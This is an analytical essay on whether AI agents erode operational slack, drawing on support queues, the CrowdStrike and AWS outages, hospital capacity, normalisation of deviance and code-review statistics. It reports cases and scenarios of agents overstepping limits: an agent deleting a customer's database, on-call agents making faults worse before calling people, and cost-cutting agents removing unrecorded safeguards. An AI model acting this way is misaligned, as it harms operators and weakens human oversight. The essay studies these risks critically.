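Suppose a supplier has enough staff to help ten customers a day with unusual problems. A customer who asks alone gets help the same day. If 1,000 ask on the same morning, the last will wait 100 days and the average customer about 50. If each can keep operating for five days on old records and improvisation, as PocketOS did for two days, only 50 of the 1,000 will get help in time. Doubling the staff would raise that to 100. A thousand customers is a realistic number, since Railway counts more than 1.8 million users and developers in its community.

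A public appeal works even worse when many people make one at once. Crane's post stood out because it was unusual, but 1,000 similar posts in one week would compete for the attention of the same readers and the same chief executive.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally created this kind of demand by sending out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected every machine that had not yet received it. But many of the crashed machines could not stay running long enough to download a correction, so somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file.

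If each computer had needed 15 minutes of hands-on work, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours. CrowdStrike's roughly 8,000 employees would have needed more than a month to do them, even working eight hours every day on nothing else. Yet six days after the outage, the company's chief executive said that more than 97 per cent of the Windows machines running its software were back online. Some had recovered after repeated restarts, and Microsoft and CrowdStrike had published repair instructions and tools for everyone to use. Customers' own technicians did much of the remaining work, walking from machine to machine.

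Those technicians were a form of slack that grows with the number of customers, unlike a supplier's goodwill. The recovery was uneven. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, many more than its American rivals, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the backlog after the computers restarted.

The ten-a-day limit applies to help that takes separate work for each customer. If 1,000 Railway customers lost their volumes for the same reason, engineers might write one program to restore them all and clear the queue in a day. One program wouldn't work if every customer had lost something slightly different. AI agents could help a good deal in that case, because they can work on many different repairs in parallel.

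### Automated support and shared AI suppliers

An automated support system can answer 1,000 customers at once, and for the most common mistakes, a quick standard answer helps more than a thoughtful one three days later. Railway already uses such a system for some requests. In *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), Railway's bot told a customer who had just deleted a volume that an email would contain a link to restore it. The advice was right, but the bot gave the year of the deletion as 2025, which would have put the deadline for restoring the volume almost a year in the past.

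Standard answers are less useful when the best remedy is undocumented. A bot that had read all of Railway's documentation in April 2026 would have told Crane that the deletion was permanent. An employee might have said the same, as the reply to antjanlaban shows. PocketOS needed someone who knew about the disaster backups and had the authority to use them for a purpose they were not made for. A company could give an AI agent that knowledge and authority, but an agent with access to every customer's last copy would be a serious hazard.

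The help available in an emergency also depends on what the supplier does with the time it saves. Suppose its staff handle ten requests a day, nine of them routine, and a bot takes over the routine ones. If the supplier keeps all its support staff, they have far more time for unusual requests. If it cuts nine-tenths of them, customers will notice no difference on an ordinary day, because the remaining staff can still handle the one unusual request. In an emergency, the original staff could have dropped their routine work and handled ten unusual requests a day, clearing 1,000 in 100 days. The smaller staff would need 1,000 days. The routine work had justified employing people who could also help in an emergency, but the accounts didn't record this benefit.

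Suppliers may also receive more requests. Railway's support page includes instructions for AI assistants that help customers write to the company. This help should make requests clearer, but it also makes them easier to send, and the effort of writing one used to keep some trivial requests out of the queue.

When firms share an AI supplier, they are more likely to need help at the same time. PocketOS, like thousands of other firms, was using a popular coding tool with a leading model. If a change to such a model made it slightly more likely to delete things, many of those firms could lose data in the same week, and they would turn to the same few hosting companies for help. Some of the hosts' support bots and repair agents might run on the model that caused the losses, and the hosts might have to switch them off just as the requests arrived. Nobody has yet recorded a failure of this kind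 on the scale of CrowdStrike's, but the conditions for one are common.

A customer can pay for a better place in a supplier's queue, as Railway's largest customers do. This protects the customer when it is the only firm in trouble. But if all 1,000 customers need help at once and 200 of them have paid for priority, a supplier that can help ten a day will take 20 days to reach the last of the 200, and the other 800 will wait until then.

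## Spare staff time and the speed of automated response

Customers can wait a long time for help even when there is no emergency, because requests arrive unevenly and the wait depends on how often a staff member is free to take one. When AI agents take over part of the work, a company has to decide whether to keep its staff's spare time or cut it.

### The simplest queue

Queueing theory's simplest model has one worker, with jobs that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. Let *u* be utilisation, the share of time the worker is busy. In the long run, the chance that exactly *n* jobs are ahead of a new one, counting the one in progress, is (1 − *u*) × *uⁿ*. The average number ahead is therefore *u*/(1 − *u*), and the average wait is that number multiplied by the average length of a job. If jobs take an hour on average, the results are as follows.

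| Time busy | Average wait | Time to clear ten extra jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 50 hours |
| 90% | 9 hours | 100 hours |
| 95% | 19 hours | 200 hours |

Raising utilisation from 80 to 95 per cent gets about a fifth more work from the worker but makes jobs wait nearly five times as long. Waits rise so steeply because only spare capacity can reduce a backlog. When jobs are queuing, the worker finishes one an hour, but at 95 per cent utilisation another 0.95 arrive in that time, so the queue shrinks by only 0.05 jobs an hour.

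The model is crude. If every job took the same time, waits would be half as long, though they would rise just as steeply. People also hurry when a queue builds up, which shortens it but makes them less careful. A worker counts as free if they can drop what they are doing when something breaks, as an engineer tidying old documentation can.

### An on-call team before and after agents

Suppose four engineers each look after a quarter of a company's systems. Jobs take an hour on average, and each engineer is busy 80 per cent of the time. AI agents then take over three-quarters of the jobs, all of them routine. The company can keep all four engineers, or keep one to handle the remaining jobs.

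| | Four engineers, no agents | Agents and four engineers | Agents and one engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time busy | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Average wait | 4 hours | 15 minutes | 4 hours |
| Time busy if unusual problems rise by 20% | 84% | 24% | 96% |
| Average wait if the rise lasts | 5 hours 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 24 hours |

As with the supplier that cut its support staff, keeping only one engineer causes delays when unusual problems become more common. These problems were a quarter of the original team's work, so a 20 per cent rise in them added only 5 per cent to the total. The same rise adds 20 per cent to the single engineer's work, because the engineer handles nothing else, and after a 25 per cent rise the engineer would never catch up. The last row is a long-run average that a queue this busy would take months to reach, so one bad week would do less damage.

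The example understates how much service would worsen with a single engineer, because it makes two favourable assumptions. The first is that unusual jobs take no longer than routine ones. If they take 75 minutes and routine jobs take 55, the original average is still an hour, but the single engineer is busy all the time and falls steadily behind. A manager who planned the cut using last year's average would not foresee this. The second assumption is that the original engineers never helped one another. If any of the four could have taken any job, the original wait would have been about 45 minutes, so cutting the team to one would make the wait more than five times as long, even though that engineer is no busier than each of the four was.

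Somebody also has to be available at night. According to LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026), Google's reliability teams aim to limit on-call work to 25 per cent per engineer to prevent burnout. If that means a quarter of each engineer's time, keeping one person on call around the clock takes at least four engineers, however little work there is. Google's *On-Call* explains that most of these teams have not fully automated their operational tasks and so need a person to contact when a problem escalates. The engineers' spare time is designed slack because the limit protects it, unlike spare time that exists only because the work happens to be light.

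### Hospitals without a free bed

A shortage in one department can spread until every department depends on the others. Richard Cook, who later studied the software company's shared on-call rota, and Jens Rasmussen described this in hospitals in *Going solid* (2005). The title is nuclear-power slang. A steam boiler is manageable while it contains both water and steam, partly because steam compresses and so cushions changes in pressure. A boiler that fills completely with water has "gone solid", and its behaviour changes suddenly and becomes hard to control.

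At a large American hospital, a surgical team was finishing a routine operation but had to wait to transfer the patient because the recovery room was full. One patient there needed an intensive-care bed, which was occupied by someone well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed was occupied by someone who was ready to go home but waiting for a relative to provide transport, so the operating theatre was in effect held up until the relative arrived.

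Hospitals are normally loosely coupled, so if intensive care is full, staff can keep a patient in the emergency or recovery room for a while. When those rooms fill up too, a late discharge on one ward can stop surgery on another floor. One hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. In another case, doctors routinely started operations before a bed was free, assuming one soon would be. They had already anaesthetised a patient when someone due to leave intensive care got worse and still needed the bed, so they had to cancel the operation.

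Cook and Rasmussen observed that staff in a full hospital also start hiding beds. They may claim that an empty bed is still being cleaned, or keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the place for someone else. This deliberately hidden slack protects one unit's patients but keeps the rest of the hospital full. An AI agent that managed beds could remove some of the pressure, for instance by arranging the relative's visit a day earlier. It could also find and fill the hidden beds, leaving no unit with any in reserve.

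Cook and Rasmussen had similar doubts about ordinary hospital software. They thought it might make a hospital safer at first, but that managers could use up the gain by running the hospital closer to its limit, while the software tied departments more tightly together. Their evidence is a model and a handful of cases, and they acknowledged that there was little research on the subject. They didn't measure how many more accidents a full hospital has. They explained that managers tolerate full hospitals because spreading fixed costs over more patients may improve the accounts, as long as nothing goes badly wrong.

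### Where saved time goes

Like a hospital with empty beds, the company with four engineers and 15-minute waits has spare capacity, but it may not keep it for long. Cook and Rasmussen quoted what they called Hirschhorn's law of stretched systems, which holds that "every system always operates at its capacity". When an improvement frees capacity, people use it to do more.

David Woods has made this law a central part of resilience engineering. According to Counter-Errorism's *Episode 15*, a summary of a 2025 interview, Woods said that leaders rarely use a new technology to lower workloads or create a buffer. In an earlier essay, Woods argued that they use improvements to do more, faster and in more complicated ways. Average performance improves, but a larger share of the remaining failures are large collapses. Woods cited Carlson and Doyle (2000), who showed that systems tuned for efficiency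 cope well with the disturbances their designers expected and badly with others.

Anthropic is an example of both uses of saved time. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, engineer Sachin Malhotra describes an agent that responds first when the company's system for building and testing software fails. Malhotra says it has taken over the tedious parts of the job and left more time for long-term reliability improvements. That time is slack as long as Malhotra can drop those improvements in an emergency. But the company's software engineers also ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and Malhotra argues that only agents can keep up with the testing this requires.

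If incidents rose in proportion to code, agents would have to resolve seven out of every eight to keep the engineers' workload unchanged. In the staffing example, agents took over only three-quarters of the jobs, so four engineers would face 6.4 jobs an hour and could finish only four. Incidents may rise more slowly than code, since Anthropic still requires a named owner and an approval for each change, and better testing could make each change safer. But a company can't tell whether agents have created spare time without counting the work they have added.

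Individuals may overextend themselves in the same way. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described running two or three projects in parallel with AI and feeling almost entirely drained after an hour or two. Someone that drained may have free hours on their calendar but little attention left for an emergency.

The word "always" makes the law too strong. There are exceptions where an explicit rule keeps people from using up the margin. Google limits on-call work, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart even when airlines would like more flights. The law is more believable as a prediction about spare time that no rule protects, which includes most hidden slack.

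### The AWS outage of October 2025

Automation can also shorten the time between a fault and its consequences. On 20 October 2025, two copies of the same program at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, interfered with each other and started an outage that lasted more than fourteen hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Software finds it through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines.

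AWS has hundreds of thousands of these address records for DynamoDB alone, far too many to update by hand. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate locations so that if one fails, the others can carry on. Just before midnight in Seattle, the following happened:

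1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It then ran into unusual delays while applying the plan.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The faster Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. The delayed Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
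5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in use. This removed every address for the database and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

The redundancy was part of the cause, since a single Enactor could not have overwritten another's work. A person replacing the plan by hand might or might not have noticed that many newer plans existed. Ordinary software could prevent the error more reliably by checking the plan's age a second time immediately before each replacement.

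AWS engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the outage had already disrupted the service that rents out virtual computers. One of that service's programs must check in with each physical server every few minutes, and those checks had failed while the database was down. When the database returned, the program tried to reconnect to all the servers at once, but there were so many that attempts expired before it could finish them. Each expired attempt went back into the queue. This is worse than the simplest queue, in which a long wait does not create more work.

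AWS had no established procedure for this. The engineers cautiously tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began restricting new work and restarting selected machines. That cleared the queue in a little over an hour. But new virtual computers were still slow to receive their network settings, so an automatic health check marked some working equipment as faulty and removed it from service, which left less equipment to handle customers' traffic. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers stopped it at 9:36 by switching off the automatic removal.

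Outside help was also harder to get. For almost three hours, customers could not open or update support cases. AWS's support centre had moved to another region, as designed, but a separate system then gave invalid account information and locked legitimate customers out.

The outage shows that fast processes can each complete a reasonable step and together produce a state that none of them can repair. It is not evidence about the judgement of AI agents, because these programs followed fixed rules. Afterwards AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also decided to limit how much equipment a load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can lose when health checks fail. That limit restores some of the time the automation had removed.

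In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro, an executive at the network company Cisco, imagined an outage caused by AI agents. One agent doubles the capacity of a slow database. Another treats the extra capacity as waste and starts merging machines, while a third sends more traffic through them. The database goes down within two minutes, and engineers need three days to work out why. Vaccaro argues that an agent can't reliably tell whether another agent's action was deliberate or a mistake, so it can't know whether to reverse it.

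The scenario is invented, and Vaccaro runs a Cisco division that would benefit from more spending on monitoring. Vaccaro also goes too far in describing the AWS programs as working correctly, since AWS found a defect in them. Still, the number of pairs of agents that could conflict grows quickly as agents are added, from three pairs with three agents to 66 with twelve.

### Eighteen aviation incidents

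Pilots have worked alongside several automated systems for decades, and their accidents show what happens when those systems conflict. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) presents a study by Rayo and colleagues (2025), who re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They traced what the automation did at each stage and how its behaviour diverged from the crew's understanding or from the actual situation.

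Rayo and colleagues found that one automated system on an aircraft can hide another's faults, or compensate for them until the aircraft reaches an unusual state that is harder for the crew to recover from. Crews then had trouble working out which system was in control, and some received control late and abruptly. Automation could also speed up events or misbehave during a busy phase of flight, when the crew had the least time to think. In some cases, protections that looked separate could fail together because of complicated connections.

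A water plant could have the same problem. Suppose the pumps normally run at 70 per cent of capacity and a leak grows by 1 per cent of capacity every hour. An agent that keeps the water pressure steady can hide the leak for 30 hours by running the pumps harder. If it calls the operator only when the pumps reach their limit, the pressure is about to fall and there is no capacity left. Calling at 75 per cent would give the operator 25 hours to find the leak before then. Woods recommends designing agents to adapt before they run out of room to respond, which here means treating the loss of spare pumping capacity as a fault even while the pressure is normal.

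The study can't show how often automation does more harm than good, because Rayo and colleagues looked at flights that went wrong, and automation has corrected problems on many flights that nobody investigated. They also found that crews were central to resolving automation's misbehaviour, usually by changing which systems were active. Those crews were awake, trained and already in the cockpit, whereas an on-call engineer may be asleep when an agent hands over.

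### Agents as first responders

Boris Tane, a programmer, wants agents to respond first to every software failure and is building a company around the idea. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argued that companies have designed their alerts to ration human attention. Because an alert may wake an engineer, they set the thresholds high and ignore small signs of trouble, such as a gradual 3 per cent rise in response time. An agent can investigate each sign cheaply, so a company that runs fifty checks today could run thousands. Agents would close false alarms, fix what they can and call a person only for something new, after gathering the evidence.

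The queue formula supports much of this, because a company can start another agent whenever a job arrives, so the wait for a first look almost disappears. Anthropic reports that its agent posts a first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Agents add slack for that first look, but not for the problems they pass on, which still wait for whichever engineers the company has kept.

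Lorin Hochstein, who works on software reliability, replied to Tane in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Surfing Complexity, August 2026). Hochstein expects that some teams will adopt Tane's plan and that agents will handle many failures. To do this, the agents will need permission to change live systems without approval. Eventually they will meet a problem too complex for them. Tane assumes that they will then call a person, but Hochstein worries that they will try to fix the problem themselves, make it worse and bring in people only after several failures. The engineers would then have to understand the original fault, everything the agents had changed and what the agents might do next. They might also have to work against agents that were still making changes.

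Hochstein doesn't expect better models to remove the danger. A controller that can handle more situations has to be more complex, which makes its behaviour harder for people to predict when it fails. Engineers may have much less idea what an agent would have tried than what a colleague would have, which they can usually guess, even if the agent is more capable.

In Surfing Complexity's *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, Hochstein suggests that many major incidents involve somebody's attempt to fix a minor one, and describes every such attempt as a gamble. Hochstein's other common contributor is unexpected behaviour by a system that engineers added to improve reliability. An AI agent on call would be both a repairer and a reliability system, so it could fail in either way. A tired engineer at three in the morning may also make things worse, but probably more slowly.

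Tane and Hochstein could both be right. Suppose a company has 100 failures a year and its engineers take an hour to fix each one. Agents then fix 95 in ten minutes each, but make the other five worse, so that each takes five hours. Total downtime falls from 100 hours to about 41, as Tane would hope, but five incidents last five times as long as any did before, as Hochstein fears. Tane suggests a trial in which an agent investigates a company's noisiest alert for two weeks and engineers count how often they reach a conclusion that it missed. This is a sensible test of routine work, but a two-week trial would probably not include any of the five long incidents.

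The dispute is easier to settle for investigation than for repair. An agent that only reads logs can waste time, but it can't make the fault worse. Anthropic's published starter kit gives the agent read-only access, and on Malhotra's team the agent most often proposes a fix for the on-call engineer to review. A separate agent changes live systems by itself, but mainly by gradually turning new features up or down, which is easy to reverse. Companies could also allow an agent one attempt at a repair before it must call someone. If the first attempt usually succeeds, engineers lose little sleep, and the limit prevents the series of failed repairs that Hochstein describes. A single attempt could still be disastrous, as when PocketOS lost its database to one command.

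When automation interferes with engineers' work, they need to be able to switch it off, as AWS did with its health checks, and there must be enough of them to take over the agents' work. If the company with four engineers switches off its agents, each engineer is again busy 80 per cent of the time. If it has kept only one engineer, 3.2 jobs arrive each hour but that engineer can finish only one, so about 18 are waiting after an eight-hour shift.

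## Whether agents reduce slack on balance

When agents do most of a company's work, they run equally well whether the company keeps four engineers or one. Whether slack falls depends on which protections people remove after adopting agents and which new ones agents make cheap enough to add.

### Drift towards an unseen boundary

The pressure to remove protections is much older than AI. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictured all the ways of doing a job as an area bounded by bankruptcy, a workload that staff will not accept, and unsafe operation. People constantly try small changes to how they work. Managers push for lower costs and staff prefer easier methods, which moves the work away from bankruptcy and overwork, so it tends to end up near the boundary of unsafe operation.

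Costs appear in the monthly accounts and staff feel the effort every day, but nobody gets a regular signal of how close the safety boundary is. Rasmussen thought that several layers of defence make the boundary harder to see, because a lapse in one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. At the water plant, an operator might stop walking out to check the bypass valve because the weekend shift always checks it, and the weekend shift might stop because the operator always does. Either shortcut would be safe alone. Rasmussen concluded that such defences tend to decay when cost pressure dominates, until an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour sets off an accident.

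Rasmussen applied this model to the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People in different parts of the business had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, berths and timetables. Each was trying to be cost-effective, and none could see the whole operation. Because the model is based largely on accidents, it can't show how often organisations drift towards the boundary and stop in time. In the model, safety campaigns counter this drift, but only for as long as somebody keeps them up.

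Agents could speed up the drift. Staff may find a few shortcuts a year, whereas an agent told to cut costs can try thousands of small changes. Agents may also add a safety margin that people then use up, as with hospital software. Rasmussen warned that using up the added margin can leave a system less safe than before if the improvement that created it also made loss of control more sudden.

### How a skipped check becomes normal

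The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to explain why people close to a hazard fail to see the drift. A practice that breaks a safety rule comes to seem normal to them because nothing terrible has happened yet. Vaughan studied the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Engineers had documented erosion of the seals in shuttle booster rockets for years, but each safe flight seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that the seals might fail in the cold. By then, the people urging caution had to prove that the launch was unsafe, and NASA overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts. Vaughan found that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely thought it was safe.

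Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the same thing may be happening at the companies that build advanced AI. They point to commercial pressure, reassurance from past success, warnings that never reach the people who could act on them, and weak independent oversight. They concede that their evidence also fits companies that are learning and adapting, and that because they chose their historical cases from disasters, those cases can't show how often drift leads to disaster. They study AI developers rather than the utilities that use AI, but they cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. There is no obvious reason to think water companies are exempt.

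A clean record is especially misleading when accidents are rare. Suppose a plant reviews an agent's first 300 changes, finds nothing wrong and stops reviewing. An agent that causes a serious accident once in every 1,000 changes has a 74 per cent chance of passing that review. If it makes 20 changes a day, it will cause its first serious accident after about 50 days on average.

Vaughan's concept applies to departures from rules, but rules don't usually require hidden slack. If the operator at the water plant stops phoning colleagues before closing valves, the operator breaks no rule. An inspector looking for broken rules would find the plant following its procedures more closely than before.

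### What a cost-cutter removes first

An agent that uses only recorded costs and benefits will tend to remove unrecorded slack first. Suppose a resource costs *c* a year and brings a recorded benefit *r* and an unrecorded benefit *h*. It is worth keeping if *r* + *h* is greater than *c*, but the agent will keep it only if *r* alone is greater than *c*. For most hidden slack, *r* is zero, so the agent will remove it even if *h* is greater than *c*.

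| Resource at the water plant | Yearly cost | Recorded benefit | Unrecorded benefit | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby generator | $30,000 | $50,000 | None | Keep |
| Weekly report that nobody reads | $10,000 | None | None | Cut |
| Half-hour overlap between shifts | $20,000 | None | $60,000 | Cut |

Suppose the overlap was preventing a $600,000 accident that would otherwise have a one-in-ten chance of happening each year. Removing the overlap saves $30,000 a year but adds an average of $60,000 a year in accident losses, so the plant is $30,000 a year worse off on average. Its accounts will show only the saving until an accident happens. There is a 59 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong for five years, in which case the manager would report $150,000 in savings and could reasonably ask the agent to look for more.

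A human consultant with the same spreadsheet would make the same cuts, but small items such as forgotten backups are often not worth a consultant's time, and a shift supervisor may object informally. Greater intelligence would not help an agent that has only the spreadsheet, and might lead it to find more unrecorded slack to cut. An agent that could also read the phone records and talk to both shifts might work out why the shifts overlapped.

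### Approvals that may protect nothing

The agent in this example was right about the report that nobody reads, and some people think most office procedure is like that. *Load-Bearing Nothing*, an essay by someone who builds AI agents, compares such procedure to the part of a building's structure that holds up only itself. When the essayist gave a company's workflow to an agent, the agent skipped most of the steps. Because it did the whole job, it didn't need the many approvals that had been necessary only because several people shared the work and could not see one another's part. Nor did it need the many reconciliations that corrected discrepancies arising when one person handed the work to another.

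This is probably true of many procedures, perhaps including hospitals' compulsory double-checks. But the essay gives no error rates, and a workflow that runs well without a step on ordinary days may still need it on a bad one. People also learn from work that is otherwise pointless. A clerk who approves every order for pump parts may never refuse one, but will know which pump keeps breaking. The essayist expects companies to keep a few people because customers and courts want somebody to be accountable. Those people can take the blame for a failure, but they may not be much help in repairing it if they no longer see the work they sign for.

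The old workflow may have been fragile too. One that the essayist replaced depended on a spreadsheet that three people understood, two of whom had left. An agent could reduce that fragility or recreate it. *Agents and the Hidden Cost of Making Things Easier* (2026) describes a Formula One team that ran its entire race strategy from one spreadsheet that only its maker understood. The essay predicts that employees will likewise build agents that each make one person's job easier but that nobody else can run. It blames this less on opaque technology than on nobody being responsible for making the system understandable to the next person.

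### Protections that agents make affordable

An agent could write that explanation for the next person in a few minutes. It could also run tests and rehearsals that are too expensive for staff to do. Suppose rehearsing the restart of a little-used billing system takes engineers two days and costs $2,000, but prevents only $500 of losses on average. The rehearsal isn't worth doing at that price, but if an agent can run it for $20, the company gains an average of $480 each time. The same weighing of costs and benefits that leads an agent to delete a forgotten copy can therefore lead a company to add a protection it never had.

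Mathematical proof that software works as intended is an extreme case, because the work involved used to rule it out for nearly everyone. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with a partner company, Theorem. In some cases Claude patched bugs before completing the proof. One result shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, if they do one thing at a time. A separate program checks every step of such a proof, so the check is not subject to the shared mistakes that make one model a poor checker of another.

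Companies have also invested in more ordinary protections. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to review its quality controls and change its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll back bad changes. Rollback capacity is slack in the strict sense, since it gives the company time to recover from an error that nobody foresaw.

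CircleCI, which sells software for testing code changes, found some improvement among its customers. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from its newsletter Confident Commit, draws on more than 22 million automated test runs from August 2026. Teams were running more checks on each change, the main versions of their code passed more often than at the start of the year, and they repaired broken versions sooner. But success rates were recovering from a five-year low, which the newsletter attributes to a surge in AI-written code, so some of the new checks made up for damage that AI had done. Developers also had more unfinished work, which leaves them less attention for an emergency.

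Nearly everything in these examples is designed redundancy, which means somebody had to identify the property to prove or the failure to rehearse. The shift overlap at the water plant protects against problems that nobody has identified, because two people with time to talk will mention whatever seems odd. A company that adds many tests but cuts the time staff have to talk could therefore become safer against the faults it has listed and less safe against those it hasn't. Designed protection is easier to defend in a budget meeting, because a manager can see what a test is for before deciding whether to cut it.

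### How much agents do without approval

A system's operator loses a second check whenever an agent acts without anyone's approval. The most detailed figures come from a medium-sized software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests (proposed code changes) as written by AI.

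The monthly number of pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and an AI tool reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Towards the end of the period, the company began to let AI approve some changes automatically. Many of the remaining human reviews were brief, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

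Human checking increased in absolute terms. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number with a reviewer's comment rose by roughly two-thirds, even though their share fell. The number that no person had reviewed rose about ninefold, so the company was also running far more unreviewed code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in code review comments. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 rate for changes made with AI, and to 46 per cent for other changes. The fall in both groups suggests that reviewers were short of time for all changes. Some of the fall may only reflect longer changes, because a reviewer who always writes two comments per change writes fewer per line as changes grow.

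Some companies have abolished human review on principle. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid human code review. The paper also describes a dispute between people who see human review as the bottleneck that keeps companies from benefiting from AI and people who want a person accountable at every step. In cloud operations, there are individual cases. Kiro changed a live AWS system without a second approval, and an Anthropic agent turns new features up and down by itself.

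Software companies are a poor guide to electricity, telecoms and finance. A programmer can usually reverse a change to code, but a grid operator can't undo a blackout and a bank may not recover a payment, so companies in these sectors have a reason to keep requiring approvals for longer. The allied governments' guidance of December 2025 also favours human involvement, but neither it nor the software figures show how many agents already switch power lines, reroute calls or move money without approval.

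### How well agents repair faults

Agents that act alone may still add slack if they are good at repairs. Several benchmarks from 2026 test how well agents make them. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested leading agents on a running cloud system with deliberately introduced faults. Its 90 problems include misleading background noise, failures that happen together and failures that outlast their original cause, as the queue of expired connections did in the AWS outage of October 2025. The agents handled some kinds of failure much better than others, with end-to-end results differing by up to 40 per cent.

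*Incident-Arena* (2026) consists of 20 handwritten repair tasks. It cites ITBench-AA, a test of company IT work published by IBM Research in 2026, on which the leading models scored below 50 per cent. Developers have since released stronger models, so that figure may already be out of date. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents continuously while the system changes, which is closer to real operations than separate tasks are.

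A company that plans its staffing around such scores needs to know what happens in the failed runs, because an agent that makes a fault worse would get the same score as one that leaves it alone. Benchmarks also include only the faults their designers thought of. An agent could score 100 per cent and still close the valve at the water plant, because no designer knew about the bypass.

High scores could also reduce slack indirectly, since engineers would get less practice and managers would see less reason to employ them.

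### Speed, reversals and instability

Changes did not start failing more often at the company that He and colleagues studied, as one might expect them to if agents were using up slack quickly. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By comparing developers before and after they took up AI, the researchers attributed an increase of about 50 per cent to each developer's own use of it. The rest came from company-wide changes that they could not separate from AI. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

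This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues point out that their measures miss outages and defects that surface later. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with many new systems and no limit on AI spending.

If the failure rate stays the same while the number of changes triples, as it did at this company, engineers have to deal with three times as many failures.

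Surveys of people who develop software by DORA, a research programme at Google, are less reassuring. *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) compared respondents with similar jobs and surroundings. Those who used, trusted and relied on AI more reported faster delivery but also more instability, which DORA measures with questions such as how many changes degrade a service and need a repair. In the 2024 survey, each 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 per cent lower delivery speed and 7.2 per cent higher instability, so the association with speed had reversed within a year but the one with instability had not. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, pointed to a pressure like the one Rasmussen described. He told TechTarget it was no surprise that speed had improved before stability, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

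The 2025 survey was still the newest annual one on DORA's list of publications in July 2026, but its answers predate today's agents. The answers are also self-reported at a single point in time, so they can't prove that AI caused the instability. DORA sorted respondents into seven groups, and two of these, which together made up nearly 40 per cent of respondents, combined high speed with high stability. This suggests that a company can have both.

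The two studies need not conflict. Engineers often fix a faulty change with another change instead of reversing it. Such a change would count as a failure under DORA's questions but would not appear in a count of reversals. The one company with favourable results may also differ from the average DORA respondent.

Both studies record what went wrong during ordinary work, so they do not measure slack, which is the capacity to cope with something that may not have happened yet. Two companies could have the same reversal rate even if only one has staff who can run everything by hand. The rate also falls both when developers make fewer mistakes and when reviewers notice fewer of them.

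He and colleagues did record some measures closer to slack. The load on each reviewer doubled, developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. DORA's interviews also suggest some organisations responded to AI by expecting more output. These findings point to less spare time, but none shows how staff would have coped with an emergency.

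On this evidence, software companies have probably gained automated checks against familiar faults and lost some of the human attention that catches unfamiliar ones. None of these studies measured slack directly, so it is unknown whether the gain outweighs the loss.

### A study that would measure it

Counting serious accidents would take too long. If 20 water plants each have one every ten years on average, a researcher should expect two a year. Four the next year might mean agents had doubled the risk, but four or more would also occur 14 per cent of the time if nothing had changed.

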